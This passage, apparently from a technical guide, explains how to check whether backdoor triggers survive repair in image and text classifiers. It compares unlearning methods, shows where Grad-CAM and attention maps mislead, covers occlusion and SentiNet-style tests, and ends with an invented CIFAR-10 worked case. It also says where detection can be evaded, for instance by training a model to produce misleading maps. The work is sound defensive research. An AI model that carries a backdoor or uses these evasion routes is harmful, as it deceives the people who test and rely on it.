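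Zhao and colleagues conclude that plain gradient ascent moves the trigger's effect instead of removing it, partly because the loss on the poisoned texts can grow without limit, so training has no built-in stopping point. Their remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent, adds a penalty that weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds. The method also keeps training on clean texts and discourages large changes to the weights. They report that it removes backdoors while preserving the model's usefulness.

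*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* compares its own method, TICU, with Robust Gradient Ascent and Negative Preference Optimization, a gentler alternative to plain ascent. TICU trains a model to respond the same way with and without the trigger. The table shows two of the clearest cases, both from models that label film reviews as positive or negative. The flip rate is the text equivalent of the attack success rate.

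| Model and trigger | Method | Flip rate | Accuracy with trigger | Retrained model's accuracy with trigger | Implied accuracy on target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentence structure | Negative Preference Optimization | 5.96% | 66.89% | 78.99% | about 40% |
| Llama 2, sentence structure | TICU | 19.96% | 79.35% | 78.99% | about 79% |
| BERT, added sentence | Robust Gradient Ascent | 3.61% | 84.85% | 89.40% | about 73% |
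| BERT, added sentence | TICU | 11.51% | 90.44% | 89.40% | about 92% |

The last column follows from the others. The test set has almost equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the overall accuracy is close to the average of the two class accuracies. The flip rate gives the accuracy on the non-target class, so the only unknown is the accuracy on the target class.

After Negative Preference Optimization, Llama 2 correctly classifies only about 40% of the target-class reviews that carry the trigger. The trigger, which used to push reviews towards the target label, now pushes many of them away from it. Robust Gradient Ascent leaves a milder version of the same problem in BERT. By flip rate alone, TICU still looks like the worst choice for both models.

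For Llama 2, the accuracy after Negative Preference Optimization had a standard deviation of almost 14 points across three runs, so one bad run may explain much of the drop. Large gaps were also rare, as the strongest competing method came within 5 points of the retrained model in 41 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. The comparison lists only the strongest competing method for each combination, so it doesn't show how plain gradient ascent would have done.

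### Looking for a shifted trigger in images

None of these experiments produced image heatmaps, so the effect on heatmaps is inferred. The derivatives are the same for any classifier trained with cross-entropy. If a trigger began pushing images toward "bird" instead of "airplane", the corner containing it would no longer be highlighted on the "airplane" map but would be highlighted on the "bird" map. A tester who drew only the "airplane" map and measured only the success rate would wrongly conclude that the classifier was fully repaired.

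Gradient ascent can also work well on image models. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) found that it could remove backdoors from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when the researchers had genuine triggered examples. But it was unstable and often went too far, substantially reducing accuracy on clean images.

Robust accuracy helps reveal a shift because it counts only the true label as a success. *UPGP* (2026), which proposes a different repair method, reports that the attack success rate fell by 96.34 percentage points on average, while robust accuracy rose by 83.68 points. The 12.66-point difference represents inputs that moved from the target class to another wrong class. Only a control model would show how many of these errors the trigger caused.

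The total doesn't show whether the wrong answers are concentrated in one class. They can be very uneven in a related task, making a classifier forget a whole class. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) reports that after a CIFAR-100 model forgot "willow tree", it labelled 25% of the willow pictures "palm tree", 17% "forest" and 14% "oak tree". Such clustering is reasonable when the right label is no longer available, but suspicious in a trigger test, where the model can still give the right label. A tester should count the predicted classes for triggered photographs, with airplanes included, and compare the counts with a control model's.

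The equivalent for heatmaps is to draw one map per class, or ten for CIFAR-10. Subtracting the average of the ten raw maps from each one removes any heat that all the classes share, which can't affect the probabilities. In the two-class example, the corner then has a value of 6 for "airplane" and −6 for "frog" in the original model, and −6 and 6 after the shift.

A normal-looking map for the true class does not show that the trigger has stopped working. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, dropped from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues present this robustness as a strength of the method. In a trigger check, however, the "frog" map can look perfect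 while the model gives another class almost all the probability.

### A slope of zero

Grad-CAM can also miss a trigger when the network has more than one layer after the pooling, as Hoang's does. Its weights are gradients at one particular image, so they may not reflect a square that works by switching off a unit in those layers.

Suppose a unit in the first dense layer computes $\text{ReLU}(1-F)$, where $F$ is the mean of the trigger channel, and the next layer multiplies the result by −4 and adds it to the "airplane" score. On the ordinary frog photograph, $F$ is 0, so the unit outputs 1 and the "airplane" score falls by 4. With the square, $F$ is 2 and the unit outputs 0, which removes the penalty and so raises the score by 4.

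Grad-CAM shows none of this on either photograph. When the square is present, a small change in $F$ leaves the unit at 0, so the slope is zero and the channel gets no weight. Without the square, the slope is 4, but the feature map it multiplies is zero everywhere. HiResCAM uses the same slopes and is also blank in both cases.

An intervention could leave a model in this state if it removed a direct connection between the square and "airplane" but not an indirect one. It is unclear how often this happens in trained networks. The tester can detect it by comparing the "airplane" scores for the two photographs, because a difference of 4 points with no heat in the corner means that the map does not show everything that affects the score.

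### Features that outlast the repair

Min and colleagues found that models judged clean by their success rate can retain features of the trigger, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found the same. A class activation map can miss these features because it multiplies each feature map by a weight. In the two-channel example, if an intervention sets the trigger channel's weight to 0 for both classes, the corner is blank on both maps even though the channel's value there is still 8. The square no longer affects any answer, but the network can still detect it, and later training could make that response affect answers again.

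To look for leftover features, a tester has to leave out the class weights. One way is to square the value in each feature map and add up the squares at each location. In the example, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 16 & 4 \\ 4 & 64 \end{pmatrix}$$

with 73% of the total in the corner, whatever weights the final layer uses. This figure, too, needs comparing with a control model's.

Sometimes a class activation map shows that a repair is superficial when the success rate doesn't. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a deliberately crude way to make a model forget a class, which is to lower only the class's bias, the constant in its score, until the model almost never predicts that class. The model then does very well on the usual measures of forgetting, so the paper uses this method to test those measures. The bias isn't part of a class activation map,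 so if someone suppressed "airplane" this way, the map would highlight the corner as strongly as before, even though the success rate would collapse.

### Maps used as training targets

Some repairs for planted triggers also use heatmaps in training, which makes the maps weaker evidence afterwards. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network, the teacher, on a small set of clean images (5% of the training data in the main experiments). It then trains the original network, the student, to classify the same images correctly while matching the teacher's *attention maps* at three depths.

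Their preferred attention map is the sum of squares from the previous example, so it has no class weights and isn't a class activation map. If $Q_T$ and $Q_S$ are the teacher's and student's maps at one depth, the penalty for a mismatch is

$$\left\lVert \frac{Q_T}{\lVert Q_T\rVert} - \frac{Q_S}{\lVert Q_S\rVert} \right\rVert$$

The division removes differences in overall brightness, so the student only has to copy the pattern of the teacher's map. A constant $\beta$ weights the penalty relative to the classification loss.

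Li, Lyu and colleagues also recommend attention maps as an intuitive way to judge whether a repair has worked. They show maps from models repaired by several methods, for an image with a trigger in the bottom-right corner. They write that, at the deepest of the three levels, the models repaired by fine-tuning, mode connectivity repair and their own method "pay almost no attention" to that corner.

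The success rates for the same attack were 17.18% after fine-tuning, 4.77% after attention distillation and 4.65% after mode connectivity repair. A clean model as accurate as the fine-tuned one (81%) would have a rate of about 2% if its mistakes were evenly spread across classes. So the fine-tuned model predicted the attacker's target class about eight times as often as expected, even though its map showed little activation in the corner with the trigger. The map covers only one image, and the repair may have worked on that image while failing on others. The attention map also leaves out the class weights, so it can't show how much a faint response affects the prediction.

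The student's map doesn't highlight the corner containing the trigger, but this is less independent evidence than the same result from the fine-tuned model, because the student was trained to match its teacher's maps. The check isn't entirely circular, since the training used only clean images and the test image carried the trigger. But the teacher was also a fine-tuned model, and that kind of model still had a 17.18% attack success rate, so a student could match its maps perfectly and keep part of the backdoor. Li, Lyu and colleagues found that, with enough training, a student overfits to its "partially purified" teacher, and they recommend stopping early.

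Their better evidence is the attack success rate, which was not part of the training loss. Averaged over six attacks, it fell from 99.04% to 7.22% after attention distillation, compared with 37.36% after fine-tuning alone. They also argue that their method beats mode connectivity repair on one attack because its maps are brighter away from the trigger. That is weak support, since they trained the student to copy where the teacher's map was bright. The success rates for that attack are much stronger evidence: 9.18% with their method and 32.95% with mode connectivity repair.

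Using the map only to choose when to stop can also create a false improvement. Suppose an intervention has no effect, the true trigger share stays at 30%, and the measured share varies between epochs with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If the tester keeps the epoch with the lowest share out of 14, that share will average about 20%, an apparent improvement of 10 points. Measuring the chosen model again on new photographs removes the part of this error due to the choice of photographs, but not the part due to the model, because some epochs may produce maps that highlight the trigger less even though the model relies on it just as much. A tester can avoid both parts of the error by fixing the stopping point in advance or choosing it with a measure that doesn't involve the map.

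People who control a model's training can also make it produce misleading maps, so a supplier's maps are weak evidence that a model is clean.

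## Confirming the reading with direct tests

In a direct test, the tester changes the image, runs the model again and compares the outputs. This measures the trigger's effect, which a class activation map can only suggest. The test doesn't use feature maps or gradients, so training a model to produce misleading maps doesn't distort the result in the same way.

### Adding the trigger to clean images

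The tester starts with photographs from every class, including the target class, and makes a stamped copy of each. Lin and colleagues write the stamping as

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot P$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $P$ is the trigger pattern and $M$ is a mask with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel. For the white square, $M$ is 1 in the corner and 0 everywhere else. Values in between make the square partly transparent.

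The tester then runs the model on both copies and saves every class score, because an effect can be too weak to change the prediction. For target class $t$ and true class $y$, the trigger's effect on one photograph is the change in the margin between their scores:

$$\Delta = \big[S_t(x')-S_y(x')\big]-\big[S_t(x)-S_y(x)\big]$$

In the two-channel example, the square raises the margin of "airplane" over "frog" from −1.6 to 1.4, an effect of 3.0. If an intervention halves both of the trigger channel's weights, the margin with the square is −0.1. The model now labels the frog correctly, so this photograph no longer adds to the attack success rate, but the square still raises the margin by 1.5, half the original effect. Class scores have no fixed scale, so the effect should be compared with the model's usual margins.

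The predictions belong in two tables, one for the clean photographs and one for the stamped ones, each with a row for every true class and a column for every predicted class. The diagonal gives the accuracy for each class. In the stamped table, the "airplane" column gives the trigger's success rate once the airplane photographs are left out. If the trigger now produces a different class, that class's column will have higher counts in the stamped table than in the clean one. If the square now makes an "airplane" prediction less likely, the airplane row will have more errors in the stamped table.

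Totals can hide changes that cancel out. If adding the square switches the prediction for 30 cat photographs from "cat" to "dog" and for another 30 from "dog" to "cat", neither column changes. Counting the photographs whose prediction changes when the square is added reveals these switches. The tester should make the same tables and counts for the control model.

### Covering or restoring the region

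In the occlusion test from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Covering a Pomeranian's face made that probability drop sharply, and if a ball in the picture was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the prediction was most sensitive to covering the wheel. A strong feature response is therefore a poor guide to which parts of an image would change the prediction if covered.

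A sliding square can miss a trigger if no single position covers enough of it. When Lin and colleagues drew their boxes from occlusion maps, the recovering rate for a 60-pixel trigger on ResNet-50 was 92% when the trigger was in the corner and 15% when it was placed at random. They attribute the drop to the square's fixed steps. A tester who knows where the trigger is can cover all of it at once.

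The main objection to covering part of an image is that it produces images unlike any in the training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the image was covered, they had little to do with the picture. The network was apparently responding to the pattern of black squares.

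If covering a region with a single patch changes the classifier's answer, the patch itself may be the cause. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) points out that a grey square on an empty background may look like a 0, or part of an 8 or 9, to a digit classifier.

Restoring the original pixels avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues argue that clean and stamped photographs both resemble the training data, since a backdoored model saw both kinds in training. A control model, however, has never seen the square, so part of its reaction may be to an unfamiliar object. The argument is also weaker when the restored box covers only part of the trigger, because neither model trained on images with a partial trigger.

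If the tester stamped the trigger onto a photograph, restoring the original pixels under the whole trigger gives back the clean copy, which the model has already classified. The tester learns more by restoring the region the map highlights, as in Lin and colleagues' recovering rate.

For images with no clean version, such as the radiographs with a metal token, the tester should try several fillings, including noise, a blur and the average colour of the surroundings. One filling isn't enough. When Jain and colleagues made LIME explanations for a ResNet-50 using eight different colours for the hidden parts of the image, the explanations for different colours agreed little more than random ones would. With a vision transformer, the tester can instead delete the input tokens for the region without replacing them. In the same experiments, a transformer treated this way mostly kept its original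 prediction or chose a related class. Retraining a ResNet on partly covered images also reduced the bias from the filling, but it would change the model under test.

Direct tests need a neutral patch for comparison, just as the maps do. In a stamping test, subtracting the neutral patch's average effect from the trigger's leaves the effect of the trigger's appearance. A covering test compares covering the trigger with placing the same cover over an unimportant region elsewhere in the image.

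### How closely Grad-CAM agrees with occlusion

Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion to judge whether Grad-CAM was faithful. They masked patches of each of 2,510 photographs of everyday objects from PASCAL VOC 2007, measured the change in the class score, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the heat on the map. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the locations in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

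Grad-CAM scored 0.254 and Guided Grad-CAM 0.261. The other methods scored 0.220 (c-MWP, which traces a class's evidence back through the network), 0.208 (CAM) and 0.168 (Guided Backpropagation). Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than existing methods. It scored higher than these three, but 0.254 is a low correlation. If the score is a Spearman correlation, and heatmap intensity and occlusion effect are jointly normally distributed, the hotter of two random locations would have the larger occlusion effect about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

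Part of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps, which are affected by the same bias as any covered image and also depend on the size of the mask. Selvaraju and colleagues tried square masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35 pixels for a clear but smooth picture.

The figure also says little about triggers, because it gives every location equal importance. Spearman's formula for $n$ locations is

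$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a location's two ranks. Take an 8 by 8 grid on which the trigger's cell has the largest effect on the score. A map that ranks this cell first and orders the other 63 at random would have an average correlation of only 0.05. A map that ranks the trigger's cell last and gets the order of the others exactly right would score 0.91, although it would be useless for a trigger check. A tester therefore has to measure agreement at the trigger itself, in the model under test.

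### Varying the size, position and contrast

A result for one square may not hold for a slightly different one. In Lin and colleagues' backdoored models, larger triggers at a fixed position had higher success rates. An intervention that used only the original square may also have taught the model to ignore that square and little else.

For the white square, a reasonable set of variants would be widths of 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixels, several positions including the other corners, and opacities of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, set through the mask $M$. Testing the variants on the original model identifies those that worked before the intervention, and it matters most that these no longer work on the treated model. The neutral patch has to match the trigger's size, because a large patch of any kind hides part of the animal.

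Trying many variants makes it likely that one will look bad by chance. If a variant stands out, the tester should test it again on new photographs before concluding that the backdoor has survived.

### Moving the highlighted region to other images

Stamping a pattern onto photographs tests only the pattern that the tester has in mind. If the map highlights something else, copying that region onto other photographs shows whether they then get the same prediction. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) bases a defence on this test, which it applies to one incoming image at a time.

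1. Draw the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keep everything above 15% of its maximum.
2. Run the model on separate segments of the image to find other classes that may be present, and make further versions of the region by subtracting the maps for those classes. This helps to separate a trigger from, say, the face beside it.
3. Paste each candidate region onto 100 clean images and count how many change to the incoming image's predicted class.
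4. Fill the region with noise instead, paste it onto the same images, and record the model's average confidence.

A large piece of any object, pasted onto other images, will change many predictions just by covering what was there. SentiNet therefore also fills the same area with noise and measures the model's confidence. Noise over a large area lowers that confidence. A small trigger also changes many predictions, but noise over the same area leaves the model confident. SentiNet learns the normal range of both the number of changed predictions and the confidence under noise from clean images, and flags anything outside it.

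The trigger fooled a face-recognition network on 368 of 400 images, and SentiNet caught 365 of these. It did worse on the traffic-sign network from Gu and colleagues, where it caught 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean images. Chou and colleagues suggest that this network's coarser heatmaps, 12 cells wide instead of 16, included too much of the sign.

Large triggers are harder to detect. When Chou and colleagues made patches with a size ratio above 0.35 partly transparent, the patches could escape detection and still fool the model about 90% of the time.

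Chou and colleagues also tried to design patches that fooled the model without being highlighted. At best, about 10% of attempts did both. This is encouraging, but the attacker in that experiment controlled only the pixels in the patch. Someone who trains the model has more options, such as teaching it to treat the noise pattern as another trigger. To counter this, Chou and colleagues propose choosing the noise after training has ended. A neutral patch should also be chosen after training.

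The useful figure in a before-and-after check is the number of images that change in step 3, compared across the original, treated and control models. A low number is weak evidence if the map missed the trigger, because the tester will have moved the wrong region. This test therefore supplements stamping but can't replace it.

### When the map and the tests disagree

The table gives the most likely explanation for each combination of results. "Highlighted" means clearly hotter than in the control models, and "effect" means a larger change than both the control models and the neutral patch show.

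| Map | Direct tests | Likeliest explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | Effect | The model still relies on the trigger. | Change or extend the intervention, then repeat the tests on new photographs. |
| Highlighted | No effect | The features still respond to the trigger, but the response supports all classes about equally, or Grad-CAM has put heat where the model doesn't use it. | Draw the difference map, and HiResCAM if the network flattens its feature maps. Don't prune further because of the heat alone. |
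| Not highlighted | Effect | The map explains the wrong class, has lost its negative values, or can't show this kind of trigger. | Treat the model as unrepaired. Find the class that gained or lost predictions and draw its raw map. |
| Not highlighted | No effect | The intervention has ended reliance on the trigger in the form tested. | Vary the trigger, then look for leftover features. |

When the class activation maps and the direct test disagree about whether the trigger changes the output, the direct test takes precedence, provided it used enough photographs. If the trigger changes the output for none of 100 independent photographs, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 photographs, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

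Even the result in the last row doesn't rule out a dormant backdoor. Xue and colleagues distinguish checks on a model's behaviour from checks on its parameters, and note that some unlearning methods aim only to match a retrained model's behaviour on relevant inputs. The direct tests here all check behaviour, so a model could pass them even if its weights differ from a clean model's in ways that matter if it is trained further.

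### An invented case from start to finish

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A team has downloaded a CIFAR-10 classifier that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. The team found that a 4-by-4-pixel white square in the bottom-right corner makes the classifier label images "airplane". They fine-tune it on trusted photographs, half of them stamped with the square and correctly labelled. They also train five control models on the public training set, without the square.

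Before drawing any maps, the team chooses the last convolutional layer, the "airplane" score before softmax, and 200 test photographs from the other nine classes. The neutral patch is a grey square of the same size. The prediction tests use all 10,000 test photographs, 9,000 of which aren't airplanes.

| Measure | Original | Treated | Controls, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.6% | 82.1% | 82.4% (81.9–82.8) |
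| Trigger share, white square | 61% | 6% | 5% (4–7) |
| Trigger share, grey square | 5% | 4% | 4% (3–5) |
| Non-airplanes labelled "airplane", white square | 96.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% (1.7–2.6) |
| Non-airplanes labelled correctly, white square | 3.1% | 81.2% | 81.6% (81.0–82.1) |
| Airplanes labelled correctly, white square | 99.6% | 83.5% | 84.0% (82.8–85.1) |
| Effect on the margin, white minus grey | 8.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) |

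The original model's map highlights the corner, so the method can detect this trigger. After fine-tuning, every figure is within the range of the controls. The airplane row shows no suppression, and no other class gains in the full prediction table. The case belongs in the last row of the four-way table, so the team next varies the square. The next table gives the share of non-airplane images labelled "airplane".

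| Stamp | Original | Treated | Controls, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 4 by 4, half transparent | 71.0% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| White, 4 by 4, moved 4 pixels left | 58.3% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| White, 6 by 6 | 98.0% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Grey, 6 by 6 | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

With the larger white square added, the treated model classifies 2,466 of the 9,000 photographs as "airplane", compared with about 207 for a typical control. The grey square of the same size has almost no effect, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain the result. The team redraws the maps with the larger square, which overlaps four cells and has an area baseline of 6.25%. The trigger share is 23% in the treated model and 8% in the controls.

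The team then takes a photograph in which the larger square triggers an "airplane" prediction, cuts out the highlighted 8-by-8-pixel block, and pastes it onto 100 new photographs in the same place. The treated model changes its prediction to "airplane" on 29 of them, compared with 3 when the block contains noise. The block's contents therefore affect the prediction, which shows that the backdoor has survived.

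The first map correctly showed that the treated model no longer used the original square to support "airplane". Fine-tuning on one exact square had taught the model to ignore that square but had only weakened its response to similar ones.

The team starts again from the original model and fine-tunes it with white squares of many sizes, positions and opacities. They hold out some shapes for the final test, including a 5-by-7-pixel rectangle. This time the model classifies 2.6% of non-airplane images stamped with the rectangle as "airplane", compared with 2.4% in the controls, and the results for the other stamps are also within the controls' range. The team records the model as repaired for the kinds of white patches tested, and lists them.

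### What a report of the check should state

- The model's architecture and final layers, the intervention, and how many control models there were and how their training differed.
- The trigger's pattern, size, position and opacity, and the same details for the neutral patch.
- The number of photographs, their classes, and whether the tester chose them before the intervention and kept them out of it.
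- The mapping method, layer and class, whether the gradients came from the score or the probability, and, for a transformer, which tokens supplied them.
- The trigger region and its area baseline, with the trigger share, the raw heat, the spread across photographs and the number of empty maps.
- Clean accuracy, overall and for each class.
- The full prediction tables with and without the trigger, including photographs of the target class, and the average change in the margin.
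- Every variant of the trigger tried, with the worst result as well as the average.
- The filling used for any covered region, and the results of moving the highlighted region to other images.
- The same measurements for the original, treated and control models, with the range across controls.
- Which choices the tester fixed in advance, and whether any map or test result helped to tune the intervention or decide when to stop it.
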